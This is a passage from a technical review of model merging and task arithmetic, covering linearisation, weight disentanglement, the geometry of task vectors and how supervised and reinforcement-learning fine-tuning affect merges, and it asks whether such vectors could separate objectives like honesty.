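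Zhou and colleagues also put an upper bound on C for simple feed-forward networks. It grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs and contains the product of the largest allowed weight sizes over all the layers, which can be enormous in a deep network. The bound therefore doesn't show that the gap is small in practice. It also doesn't cover transformers, the architecture of nearly all the models in this literature. Crisostomi (2026) restates the result in a doctoral thesis, *Model Merging*, and adds that the noise, momentum and adaptive step sizes of the optimisers people use break the cancellations on which the proof relies.

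The case for applying the result to real models is therefore mostly experimental. On seven image classification tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that merging models after one epoch of fine-tuning gave about the same accuracy as merging fully trained models. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient, and the gradients of the first five epochs pointed in much the same direction as the first (cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions). In an earlier study, the same group found that fine-tuning briefly, merging, and repeating the cycle from the merged model improved results for a fixed amount of training, and that merging more often produced a better final model. Each merge restarts the separate runs from a common point, so the procedure gets closer to joint training as the cycles get shorter.

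### Learning rate and length of training

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* contains two earlier observations that fit this account. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the largest CLIP model on handwritten digits and satellite photographs at several learning rates and added the two task vectors. Higher learning rates reduced the merged model's accuracy faster than that of the individual specialists. This would follow if larger steps move the weights further from the base model, since interactions depend on the lengths of both vectors, while each specialist is affected only by its own curvature. Ilharco and colleagues suggested that high learning rates may also explain some of the uneven results with language models that other people had fine-tuned.

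They also saved task vectors at intermediate points in training. These vectors soon pointed in nearly the same direction as the final one, and the merged model's accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred steps. Most of what makes a task vector useful for addition is present early in training, when the base model's gradient has the most influence on how the weights change.

*Task Vector Descent* (2026) shows that scaling a task vector down is not equivalent to fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. Because the loss is curved, each training step slightly changes the gradients of later steps. Multiplying the finished vector by 0.5 halves both the sum of the original gradients and the contribution of these changes. Training at half the learning rate also halves the sum of the original gradients, but it cuts the contribution of the changes to a quarter. A scaled vector therefore keeps more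 of the effects of curvature than a vector of similar length trained at a lower learning rate, so the small scaling coefficients that experimenters choose can't fully undo the effects of a high learning rate.

### Running CLIP's task vectors through the linear approximation

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues directly tested the strong version of the explanation, that fine-tuned networks are in effect linear in their weight changes. They fine-tuned CLIP models in the ordinary way on the eight tasks from Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, then used the resulting task vectors in both the real network and its first-order approximation, f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0)·τ. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, the two would have performed alike.

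Even with a single task vector, the linear approximation was clearly less accurate than the fine-tuned network in all three sizes of CLIP. But the nonlinear part of the response might help with individual tasks and play no role when vectors are combined. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore repeated the addition and negation experiments, choosing the best scaling coefficient separately for the real network and the approximation.

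| Average accuracy on the eight tasks (%) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| All eight vectors added, real network | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| All eight vectors added, linear approximation | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Own vector subtracted, real network | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Own vector subtracted, linear approximation | 14.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |

The strong version of this explanation fails for addition, because much of what the merged network can do depends on curvature, which the linear approximation leaves out. In the smallest model, the approximation achieved less than two fifths of the real network's improvement over the base model, and in the largest it achieved about half.

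The linear approximation still kept more of its single-task accuracy after all eight task vectors were added. In ViT-B/32 it kept 81.9%, compared with 76.5% for the real network, and in ViT-L/14 the figures were 90.0% and 88.8%. The nonlinear part of the network's response improves each single-task model but also seems to cause interference. In the real ViT-B/32, pairs of tasks interacted little close to the base model and much more when both scaling coefficients exceeded 1, as expected from a term that grows with their product.

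For negation, the approximation did better than the real network at every size, and its ImageNet accuracy was within a percentage point of the real network's. The first-order term is therefore enough for these edits. At least in CLIP, we don't need a special account of what the network stores to explain why negation works.

The failure for addition doesn't revive the modular reading by default. It leaves open the weaker claim that responses are curved but interactions are small, and it gives no reason to think that the curved part has anything to do with objectives. (Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues went on to fine-tune inside the linear approximation itself, which improved both addition and negation.)

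It is less clear whether large language models stay closer to the linear regime than CLIP does. Much of the theory concerns the tangent kernel, which measures how similar the network's gradients are for different inputs and stays constant when training is exactly linear. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes when language models are fine-tuned, but that its direction stays remarkably stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. Both papers describe an approximate linear regime, but neither repeats the CLIP test, in which researchers applied combined task vectors to the linear approximation and compared its accuracy with the real network's.

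### How the training method changes the vector

If interactions grow with the lengths of both vectors, a training method that moves the weights less should produce vectors that combine better. Comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning is one way to test this. In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce answers from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers to problems such as maths questions, and training makes the answers that pass an automatic check more likely.

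Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, used both methods to train versions of Llama-3.1-8B on maths, code, following instructions, logic puzzles and ranking, and then merged the specialists in pairs. With task arithmetic, the models trained by reinforcement learning lost 8% of their average score, while the supervised ones lost 22%. (The paper gives 18%, but its average for the unmerged supervised models doesn't match the five scores it lists.) The difference was greatest for following instructions, where the losses were 0.9% and 25%. Scores on logic puzzles fell sharply under both methods, by 29% and 48%.

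The vectors differed greatly in length. The maths vector had a length of 6.50 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. If curvature were the same and the other vectors differed by the same ratio, interaction terms would be about seventy times smaller for reinforcement learning. Supervised training on correct answers that the model had written itself gave a length of 2.36, so part of the difference comes from using text that the model already finds likely. Ren and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning scales each update by how much better or worse an answer did than expected. The updates therefore shrink as the model succeeds more consistently, whereas supervised fine-tuning keeps changing the weights.

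Ren and colleagues think direction matters too. They found that a random weight change of the same length as the one caused by merging did little harm to either kind of specialist, while merging harmed the supervised specialists and barely affected the others. But the supervised merge also moved the weights much further. Separating the effects of length and direction would require rescaling the two kinds of task vector to the same length and repeating the merges.

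Other researchers report the opposite result. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that models trained by RLVR degrade severely under standard merging, while supervised ones merge naturally. Its reinforcement-learning updates are sparse (they change relatively few weights) and nearly at right angles to one another. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) likewise argues that existing merging methods work poorly on such vectors. Dilution might account for some of the disagreement. When Ren and colleagues simply averaged pairs of models, which halves each task vector, their reinforcement-learning specialists lost 17% instead of 8%. In any case, short vectors at right angles don't guarantee a good merge.

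Most weights also change roughly linearly during RLVR training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, saved the weights at many points during training and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time. For more than 70% of the weights, the line accounted for over 0.7 of the variation, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, it typically accounted for about 0.4. The model's log-probabilities for a fixed set of texts also changed nearly linearly during RLVR training, and the pattern held in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

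Linearity over time is different from the linearity in the Taylor expansion. A weight that moves quickly at first and then levels off fits a line badly, even if all the weights move along one straight path. The low figure for supervised fine-tuning is therefore compatible with Ilharco and colleagues' finding that task vectors settle early on their final direction. For RLVR, though, weights and log-probabilities both change steadily, so the outputs must be roughly linear in the weights along that path. Wang and colleagues also checked this inside the network. In a representative layer, the product of the change in weights and the change in inputs, which would make the response curved, was negligible.

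They also used the regularity to predict later weights from earlier ones. They multiplied the change over the first 300 training steps by a number greater than 1, which is the same as applying a task vector with a large scaling coefficient. Accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose until the coefficient reached about 3, and then fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to errors in the estimated direction, which a larger coefficient magnifies, although growing curvature would produce the same pattern. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that models extrapolated from early training, using a single dominant direction of change per weight matrix, matched or exceeded the fully trained models on a maths benchmark.

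Wang and colleagues tested several explanations for the straight paths. The paths stayed straight with a tenfold higher learning rate, with a different optimiser and without earlier supervised training. They attribute the straightness to the noisy reward, which arrives once per answer and so gives equal credit to good and bad steps within it. Rare patterns then cancel out while frequent ones accumulate. Adding artificial noise to supervised fine-tuning also made its paths straighter, raising the median fit from 0.43 to 0.58, though too much noise reversed the gain. Their mathematical analysis assumes that the model stays close to its starting point, so it isn't independent evidence that the model does. Under that assumption, training keeps pushing the weights in nearly one direction, the average gradient that makes the base model's own successful answers more likely. Such a vector could improve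 maths scores considerably without encoding any aim of being right.

On-policy distillation, like reinforcement learning, can produce short vectors. In this method, a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher scores them word by word. In *No Task Vector Is an Island*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) trained students from two base models, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, using specialists trained by reinforcement learning as the teachers. The students were slightly weaker than their teachers, but merging the students gave a better average score than merging the teachers in seven of eight comparisons. The differences were mostly under one percentage point, and the researchers don't claim statistical significance. For maths and code in SmolLM3, the students' task vectors were 60% and 69% as long as the teachers', which again fits the expectation that shorter vectors combine better.

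Length isn't the whole explanation, however. For code in SmolLM3, Zhou, Han and colleagues added a student's vector to its own teacher's, then compared the sum with each vector alone, stretched to the same length as the sum. The sum scored 1.8 points higher than the stretched teacher vector and 2.1 points higher than the stretched student vector. Each vector therefore contributed something the other didn't, even though the student had learned from the teacher on the same prompts. About 95% of the student vector's squared length was at right angles to the teacher's vector. If coding skill lay in one part of the weights, two ways of training it from the same base model should have changed largely the same part.

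## When different weight changes affect different inputs

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic needs only weight disentanglement, whether or not the network responds linearly to changes in its weights. Weight disentanglement is the property that made the merge of tasks A and B work in the two-weight model. Disentangled task vectors behave like separate parts of a network, but it is less clear that these parts correspond to objectives.

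### The definition and its error

Write D_t for the set of inputs that belong to task t, such as all photographs of cars. The definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. A network is disentangled for a set of task vectors if, for every choice of scaling coefficients within some range,

f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + … + αnτn) = f(x; θ0 + αtτt) when x is in D_t

f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + … + αnτn) = f(x; θ0) when x is in none of these sets

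The merged model has to give the same output on a photograph of a car as a model with only the car vector, and the same output as the base model on an input from none of the tasks. Equivalently, its output is a sum of terms, one for each task vector, and each term is zero outside its own task's inputs.

The pieces can be arbitrarily nonlinear in the weights. Suppose a network computes f = w1³x1 + w2³x2, both weights start at 1, and the only possible inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising the first weight to 2 increases the output on (1, 0) from 1 to 8, while the linear approximation predicts an increase only to 4. But each weight affects the output on only one of the two inputs, so the network is perfectly disentangled even though it is far from linear. Tasks A and C in the earlier model were exactly linear but not disentangled. The definition also doesn't require good performance, so a network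 can be disentangled while doing badly on every task.

To measure how far a real network falls short, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define a disentanglement error for each pair of tasks:

ξ(α1, α2) = E₁[dist(f(x; θ0 + α1τ1), f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2))] + E₂[dist(f(x; θ0 + α2τ2), f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2))]

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the inputs of the first and second task. For a classifier, dist is 1 if the two models give an input different labels and 0 otherwise. If adding a satellite vector changes the car model's label on 6% of car photographs, and adding the car vector changes the satellite model's label on 4% of satellite photographs, the error is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10.

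They mapped this error for pairs of CLIP's tasks, varying both coefficients between −3 and 3. The error is low around the base weights, but interaction becomes strong once both coefficients exceed 1. The low-error region is wider in larger CLIP models, and wider again in their linear approximations. Very close to the base weights, the error is low whatever the vectors contain, because hardly any predicted labels change. Low error is more informative further out, where each vector is long enough to have improved accuracy on its own task.

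### How training on one dataset can leave another alone

For the linear approximation, one can work out when disentanglement will hold. It depends on the neural tangent kernel, the measure of gradient similarity mentioned earlier:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0)·∇f(x′; θ0)

When the linearised network takes a training step on x′, its output on x changes in proportion to k(x, x′). In the two-weight model from the previous section, the gradient is the input, so the kernel is 0 for tasks A and B, which don't interfere, and 1 for A and C, which do. Training on a whole dataset adds up these changes, so the resulting task vector doesn't change the output on x if k(x, x′) is zero for every training example x′, or if the changes cancel.

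Any kernel also breaks down into eigenfunctions, which are fixed patterns that assign a number to every possible input. Whatever the linearised network can learn is a weighted sum of these patterns. An eigenfunction is localised if it is zero everywhere except on one task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that if the network can represent each task using only eigenfunctions localised on that task's inputs, the linearised network can do task arithmetic. This makes sense because a sum of patterns that are zero on satellite photographs is also zero there.

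Localisation is sufficient but not always necessary, because eigenfunctions that are nonzero on both tasks' inputs can cancel on one task's inputs. Suppose one eigenfunction equals 1 on the inputs of both A and B, and another equals 1 on A's inputs and −1 on B's. Neither is localised, but their sum is 2 on A's inputs and 0 on B's. Localisation is also necessary if the eigenfunctions are linearly independent on each task's inputs, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero on all of those inputs unless every coefficient is zero.

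"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" tested for localisation in CLIP using 200 images from each of two datasets, one of land photographed from above and one of cars. For each image, it summed the squares of the eigenfunctions used for the land dataset. The sums were much higher for the land images than for the cars. The separation was considerably weaker in a CLIP network with random weights. Localisation explains how the linear approximation keeps tasks apart, but it explains only part of what the real network does.

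### Fine-tuning the linear approximation itself

The test in the previous section used ordinary task vectors in the linear approximation, although fine-tuning had fitted them to the real network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then fine-tuned the approximation directly, which in most cases nearly closed the gap in accuracy on single tasks.

The new vectors also combined better. In ViT-B/32, the smallest of the CLIP models, adding all eight raised average accuracy to 76.5%, compared with 71.4% for vectors from ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting a vector reduced accuracy on its own task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary vectors, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. In ViT-L/14, accuracy after addition rose from 85.1% to 88.5%, and accuracy after subtraction fell from 18.0% to 7.9%. However, a linearised network takes two or three times as much computation to run.

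Enforcing linearity helps for images, but the benefit is much less consistent for language. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) repeated the comparison on three sizes of T5. After addition, linearised fine-tuning gave slightly lower accuracy in the smallest model, slightly higher in the middle one, and much lower in the largest (69.4% compared with 75.4%).

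As the failed merge of tasks A and C showed, linearity is also not enough by itself. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, show that in a linear network, two tasks have zero disentanglement error at every choice of coefficients only if

τ_A·∇f(x_B; θ0) = 0 and τ_B·∇f(x_A; θ0) = 0

for all inputs x_A and x_B from the two tasks. Each vector's first-order effect has to vanish on the other task's inputs. They measured departures from this condition by averaging the squared size of these products. The result was 4.1 for cars and handwritten digits, 6.6 for textures and traffic signs, and 10.1 for two datasets of land photographed from above. Of these three pairs, the one with the most similar inputs interfered most. Similar appearance can't be the only cause, because satellite photographs and house numbers also interfered badly. Across pairs of the eight tasks,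 a larger product tended to go with a greater loss of accuracy after merging (correlations between −0.61 and −0.84, depending on the model).

### Networks without pre-training

Task arithmetic failed when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned networks with CLIP's architecture but random initial weights. The ViT-B/32 specialists averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding their task vectors to the shared starting weights gave only 5.5%, compared with 5.3% for the untrained network. This suggests that task arithmetic doesn't follow simply from adding small weight changes, since it might then work from any starting point.

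Adding task vectors also failed inside the linear approximation, where interaction terms are exactly zero. Single-task accuracy was 27.8% there, and accuracy after addition was 3.8%. Long task vectors and strong curvature therefore don't explain the failure, even though a network trained from scratch moves further from its starting weights. The vectors' effects added up exactly, so the remaining explanation is that each vector changed the network's outputs on the other tasks' inputs.

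Pre-training therefore creates the disentanglement that addition relies on. It doesn't have to be CLIP's kind of pre-training, since a network pre-trained only to assign ImageNet's labels also supported addition, though its merged model kept just 52% of the specialists' accuracy. These results count against the simplest version of the linear explanation, in which small changes combine usefully whatever they encode. The base model must already have some structure that keeps the changes from interfering with each other.

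Nobody has a full account of how that structure arises. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers behind the original experiments, calls the question unanswered and asks which features of the training objective and the data are responsible. Part of the answer may be fairly ordinary. In a plain feed-forward network, a weight matrix contributes

(h·h′)(s·s′)

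to the kernel between two inputs. Here h and h′ are the activations entering the matrix for each input, and s and s′ are the sensitivities of the final output to what leaves it. If pre-training teaches a network to represent cars and satellite photographs with nearly unrelated activations, h·h′ is close to zero, and training on one will barely affect the other. Good representations of different inputs would then be enough to keep task vectors apart, whether or not the network has anything resembling an objective.

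### Objectives share their inputs

Tasks involving cars and satellite photographs are easy to separate because no image belongs to both. Different objectives, however, usually make a system act differently on the same input. For example, an agent whose objective is to reach the coin and one whose objective is to reach the wall can face the same CoinRun level, and an honest and a dishonest assistant can get the same question.

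Two vectors can't satisfy the definition of disentanglement if both change the network's output on the same inputs. Suppose one vector turns the CoinRun agent towards coins, another turns it towards the wall, and both apply to every level. With both vectors added, the output on a level would have to equal the output with the coin vector alone, and also the output with the wall vector alone. This must hold for every choice of coefficients, including zero for the wall vector. In that case, the output with the coin vector must equal the base model's output, so the coin vector can't change the output. By the same argument, the wall vector can't change it either.

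Disentanglement is more demanding than additivity because it requires each vector to affect only its own inputs. Without that requirement, several pieces of the sum could be active on the same input, and the definition would describe only additivity, which local linearity already predicts.

That requirement is also wrong for an objective. One task vector might make a model honest while another teaches it medicine. If the two were perfectly disentangled, and medical questions belonged to the medicine task, the honesty vector would have no effect on the model's answers to medical questions. But we would want the honesty vector to change what the model says about medicine while leaving its medical knowledge intact.

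Disentanglement between image datasets gives little reason to expect an honesty vector that acts only on questions where the model would otherwise lie, a narrower set of inputs than a whole subject. Cars and satellite photographs can be told apart by their pixels, whereas whether a model would lie in answer to a question depends on its knowledge and aims. Even on those questions, the vector would have to change the model's aim while leaving its knowledge available on the same input. The CLIP results are therefore evidence that weights are modular by kind of input, but they don't test whether weights are modular by objective.

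### Tasks that agree and tasks that conflict

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to the problem of shared inputs because its theory allows tasks to be related. It analyses a transformer with one layer and one attention head that answers yes or no. Each input is a series of tokens, the units of data a transformer processes. Each task has one pattern that counts towards "yes" and an opposite pattern that counts towards "no". Whichever pattern appears in more tokens decides the label, and all other tokens are irrelevant. The network starts from small random weights.

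Let ρ be the dot product of two tasks' patterns. The tasks are irrelevant to each other if ρ is zero, aligned if it is positive, and contradictory if it is negative. The edited network has weights θ0 + τ1 + ατ2, and the theorems give values of α that are sufficient for the edit to succeed.

Adding task vectors provably works for irrelevant and aligned tasks if α, the scale of the second vector, is at least 1 − ρ plus a small margin, where ρ measures how much the tasks agree. The more they agree, the smaller α can be. For contradictory tasks, no value of α gives a small error on both.

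For negation, success means a high loss on task 2 and a low loss on task 1. With irrelevant tasks, any α of zero or below works, as long as its magnitude is small enough not to damage task 1. With contradictory tasks, α can be negative, down to a limit on the order of −1/ρ². With aligned tasks, the theorem allows α to be zero or slightly positive if the tasks aren't too closely aligned, but it doesn't cover subtraction.

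The guarantee for negation is weaker than it sounds, because the base network had not learned task 2. For irrelevant tasks, setting α to zero already counts as successful unlearning. The theorem therefore shows that subtracting the second vector needn't harm the first task, but not that subtraction can remove something the base model had already learned, which is what removing an unwanted objective would require.

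The theory starts from random weights, which also seems to conflict with the failure of addition in CLIP-style networks without pre-training. The two results probably differ because the theory's inputs are clean patterns, with every irrelevant token at right angles to the relevant ones. Its data already has the separation that a real network seems to acquire in pre-training.

Li and colleagues tested these predictions with coloured handwritten digits. The network, an image model pre-trained on ImageNet, had to classify each digit as odd or even. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even ones were green. Task 2 used the same question and kinds of image, but 50% of odd digits were red in the irrelevant version, 90% in the aligned version and 5% in the contradictory one. The table gives accuracy on both tasks with the best coefficient for each purpose.

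| Relation between the tasks | Addition: task 1 / task 2 | Unlearning task 2: task 1 / task 2 | Coefficient for unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8% / 88.4% | 95.0% / 50.3% | −0.6 |
| Aligned | 95.6% / 92.5% | 95.2% / 90.5% | 0 |
| Contradictory | 79.5% / 62.5% | 94.2% / 5.0% | −1.0 |

As the theory predicts, no coefficient removed an aligned task while keeping the other, and none combined contradictory tasks well. But the unlearning results have a simpler explanation: the unlearned models were probably relying on colour, which task 1 had already taught them to do. A rule that used only colour and called every red digit odd would score 95% on task 1 and 50%, 90% and 5% on the three versions of task 2. The unlearned models matched these figures almost exactly. If they were relying on colour, subtracting the second vector had about the same effect as leaving it out.

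Colour and shape in this experiment are much like the wall and the coin in CoinRun. Both rules give the right answer on most of task 1 and differ only on unusual inputs. The irrelevant version of task 2 rewards attention to shape, and adding its vector produced a model that got 88.4% of that task right, compared with 50% for a model using colour alone. The edit therefore seems to have changed which feature the network relied on across a shared set of images. This is a small piece of evidence for separability, although the added vector may have made the model better at reading digits as well as more inclined to rely on their shape.

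Negation looks less promising when tasks are aligned. In the original CoinRun training, the intended objective and its substitute were about as closely aligned as two tasks can be. If the theory extends to such agents, negation should be least able to separate objectives that training did not distinguish.

Similar spillover occurs with text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on the first two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice* together. They then subtracted a vector trained on the first Harry Potter novel alone. A measure of how closely the model's text matched the original book fell by 37% for that novel, 35% for its sequel and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. The vector evidently contained much that the two Harry Potter books share.

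### Training for disentanglement

Several newer methods change fine-tuning so that task vectors interfere less. They produce better merges, but they all still define each task by its own set of inputs.

Yoshida and colleagues turn their condition for zero error into a penalty. While training the linearised network on one task, they also give it unlabelled inputs from the other tasks, and the loss increases if the task vector changes the network's output on them. In ViT-B/32, accuracy after adding all eight vectors rose from 74.3% with linearised fine-tuning alone to 84.5%, not far below the 87.8% they list for training on all the tasks together. For negation, accuracy on the unwanted task fell to 6.7% instead of 11.8%. Using the penalty requires knowing which inputs the edit should not affect. If two objectives applied to the same inputs, the penalty would discourage each vector from having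 any effect on the examples used to train it.

Iurada and colleagues avoid using other tasks' data. They estimate how sensitive the network's output is to each weight, then fine-tune only the least sensitive ones, leaving 90% to 99% of the weights fixed. This works because mostly the same weights are insensitive on every task. When they used one dataset to find the least sensitive 10% and set those weights to zero, accuracy on the other datasets hardly changed. Adding eight vectors trained this way gave 79.7% accuracy in ViT-B/32, compared with 76.7% for linearised fine-tuning in their experiments. Negation also improved for T5 but remained much harder than for images. In the largest T5 model, accuracy on the unwanted task fell only from 51.7% to 37.2%.

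In Iurada and colleagues' experiments, the task vectors that combined best came from changing weights that no task depended on much. A method that selects weights roughly by how specific they are to a task reached only 64.9% after addition. If each task had its own place in the network, that method should have given the cleanest results. Task vectors can therefore be easy to add and remove without corresponding to parts that already existed in the base model.

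Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, offer an explanation based on features. They treat each column of a weight matrix as belonging to one internal feature, and say that a task uses a feature if the network's output is sensitive to it on that task's inputs. They prove that if two tasks use entirely different features and the linear approximation holds, the tasks are disentangled, because training on one changes only columns that don't matter for the other's inputs. They acknowledge that real tasks often share features, so this ideal condition rarely holds.

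As a practical substitute, Liu, Yin and colleagues add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change towards right angles with one another. In ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy after addition from 84.1% to 88.2%, and the merged model matched its specialists' accuracy on average, which they take as a sign of almost no interference. However, the specialists had become weaker. Dividing the merged accuracy by the share of specialist accuracy retained suggests that the specialists averaged about 88%, compared with about 94% without the penalty, so part of the apparent gain in disentanglement comes from comparing the merged model with weaker specialists.

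Their theory also shows why it is hard to do without separate inputs. The features a task uses depend only on the base model and the task's inputs, not on the desired outputs. Two objectives that apply to the same inputs would therefore use the same features, even if the desired behaviours were very different, and the theory's condition for separating them could never hold.

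## Angles, overlaps and barriers between fine-tuned models

If fine-tuning put each objective in a separate part of the weights, this might be visible without editing them. Researchers have measured the angles between task vectors, counted how many weights the vectors change in common, and tested the networks on a straight line between two fine-tuned models. The results are easy to over-interpret because unrelated vectors also look separate by some of these measures.

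### Why task vectors are nearly at right angles

Cosine similarity measures how closely two task vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

cos(τ_A, τ_B) = τ_A·τ_B / (‖τ_A‖ ‖τ_B‖)

The cosine similarity of two task vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the two-weight model, τ_A = (2, 0) and τ_B = (0, −3) have a cosine similarity of 0, while τ_A and τ_C = (0.5, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

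In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, most pairs of CLIP task vectors are nearly orthogonal. The largest cosines are among the vectors for handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all involve reading digits, and between the vectors for the two sets of satellite photographs. Ilharco and colleagues speculate that task vectors combine with little interference because they are nearly orthogonal.

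Almost any two long lists of unrelated numbers are nearly at right angles. To see why, treat the lists as vectors, rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, and scale the other to length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size, which is 0.58 for three weights and 0.0001 for 100 million.

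Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that two tasks occupy separate parts of a network, and departures from it are more informative. A cosine of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees, which is close to a right angle, but it is 500 times the chance level for a network with 100 million weights.

Two tasks can conflict even when their vectors are at an exact right angle. Suppose two tasks in the two-weight model share the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Task D has a target of 1 on both inputs, while task E has a target of 1 on the first and −1 on the second. Fine-tuning gives τ_D = (1, 1) and τ_E = (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Their sum, (2, 0), produces 2 on the first input, where both targets are 1, and 0 on the second, where the targets are 1 and −1. Similarly, two objectives that agree in half of all situations and disagree in the rest could give vectors at right angles, and adding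 those vectors would achieve neither objective.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, prove a more general result about angles and merging. Take a merge whose scaling coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1. Its loss on task i exceeds the specialist's loss by at most

S_i C(1 + ε)

Here S_i measures how sharply the loss on task i can curve, C is an upper limit on the squared length of the task vectors, and ε grows with the largest dot product between any two of them. The bound holds whatever the vectors encode. If they are orthogonal, ε is zero and the bound is S_i C. But Zeng and colleagues point out that the unmerged base model is also within S_i C of the specialist, so orthogonality guarantees only that a merge won't be much worse than the base model. They add that this is reassuring mainly when fine-tuning had little to improve.

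They also compressed CLIP's eight task vectors into four basis vectors and rebuilt all eight from those. Four basis vectors can't exactly reproduce eight vectors that are nearly at right angles, so the rebuilt vectors must have lost some of their own content and picked up some from other tasks. In ViT-L/14, subtracting them still reduced accuracy on their own tasks to 17.8%, compared with 19.0% for the original vectors, though ImageNet accuracy was half a percentage point lower than with the originals. In the smallest CLIP model, the rebuilt vectors were less effective, reducing accuracy to 31.9%, compared with 24.0% for the originals. At least in the larger model, negation doesn't seem to depend on removing one exact direction.

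### Two agents trained on easier and harder tasks

McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared measured angles more carefully with what chance would produce. The experiment used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday digital tasks in simulated apps and hidden tests check the results. Starting from Qwen3-8B, McClendon trained one specialist on the easiest tasks, another on medium-difficulty tasks, and a third model jointly on both. The agent attempted each task six times, and training made an attempt more likely if it scored above the average of the other five. All three models learned rank-16 LoRA corrections.

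The cosine between the two specialists' task vectors ranged from 0.06 to 0.10, depending on how far training had gone. Among the weights that both specialists changed noticeably, 51.9% moved in the same direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A low cosine might be an artefact of LoRA, so McClendon measured two reference points for comparison. Pairs of random rank-16 corrections of the same shape had cosines below 0.0001, while the task vectors from two checkpoints of the same training run had a cosine of about 0.8. The cosines between specialists were far above the random baseline and far below the same-run value.

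This shows that the small shared component is real, but not that the large unshared remainder reflects a difference between the tasks. Two checkpoints of one run share all their early training. A more useful comparison would be between two specialists trained on the same tasks with different random seeds. If their cosine were also about 0.1, we could infer nothing from the angle about what each specialist had learned. McClendon trained each model only once, so this comparison isn't available. In Zhou, Han and colleagues' distillation experiment, the cosine between the student's and teacher's coding vectors was only about 0.22, despite the shared prompts.

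The cosine between the agents' vectors rose from 0.002 after the first round of training to 0.103 after the ninth, while the vectors grew about fourfold in length. The vectors were therefore closest to perpendicular when the agents had learned least. McClendon considered stopping each specialist's training when the cosine was low and the reward high, but no pair of checkpoints met both conditions.

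The merged models did about as well as the jointly trained one. TIES, one of the merging methods, drops the smallest changes and resolves conflicts over whether each weight should increase or decrease. RAM+ averages the changes to weights that changed in both specialists and amplifies the changes to weights that changed in only one.

| Model | Average partial credit | Tasks completed, out of 168 |
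|---|---|---|
| Base model | not reported | 6.6% |
| Specialist, easiest tasks | 0.379 | 12.5% |
| Specialist, middling tasks | 0.523 | 13.7% |
| Merged with RAM+ | 0.459 | 15.5% |
| Merged with TIES | 0.446 | 14.3% |
| Joint training | 0.539 | 16.1% |

The joint model completed 14 tasks that the RAM+ merge failed, and the merge completed 13 that the joint model failed. There was no significant difference between them (p = 1.00), or between the joint model and the TIES merge (p = 0.66). But there was also no significant difference between the two specialists, or between the joint model and either specialist. With 168 tasks, including 63 that nearly every model failed, the experiment could detect only large effects. It can't show that merging combined two skills, because one specialist alone did almost as well.

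Partial credit, the share of a task's tests that the agent passed, is a more sensitive measure. On it, joint training and the specialist in middling tasks each did significantly better than both merges. McClendon warns against reading much into this without repeated training runs, and notes that the merges scored closer to the average of the two specialists than to the better one. That would be unsurprising, since averaging two nearly unrelated vectors halves each of them. The comparison involves one pair of specialists, one 8-billion-parameter model and about ten rounds of training.

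The evidence is mixed on whether cosine similarity predicts how well models merge. McClendon cites Xiong and colleagues (2024), who found that raising the cosine between task vectors ruined the merged model even when each specialist model performed just as well on its own. But Marczak and colleagues (2025) found only a weak correlation between cosine and the benefit of merging. They also found that task vectors with a low overall cosine can still overlap substantially in the few directions in which each weight matrix changes most.

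### Which weights the agents change

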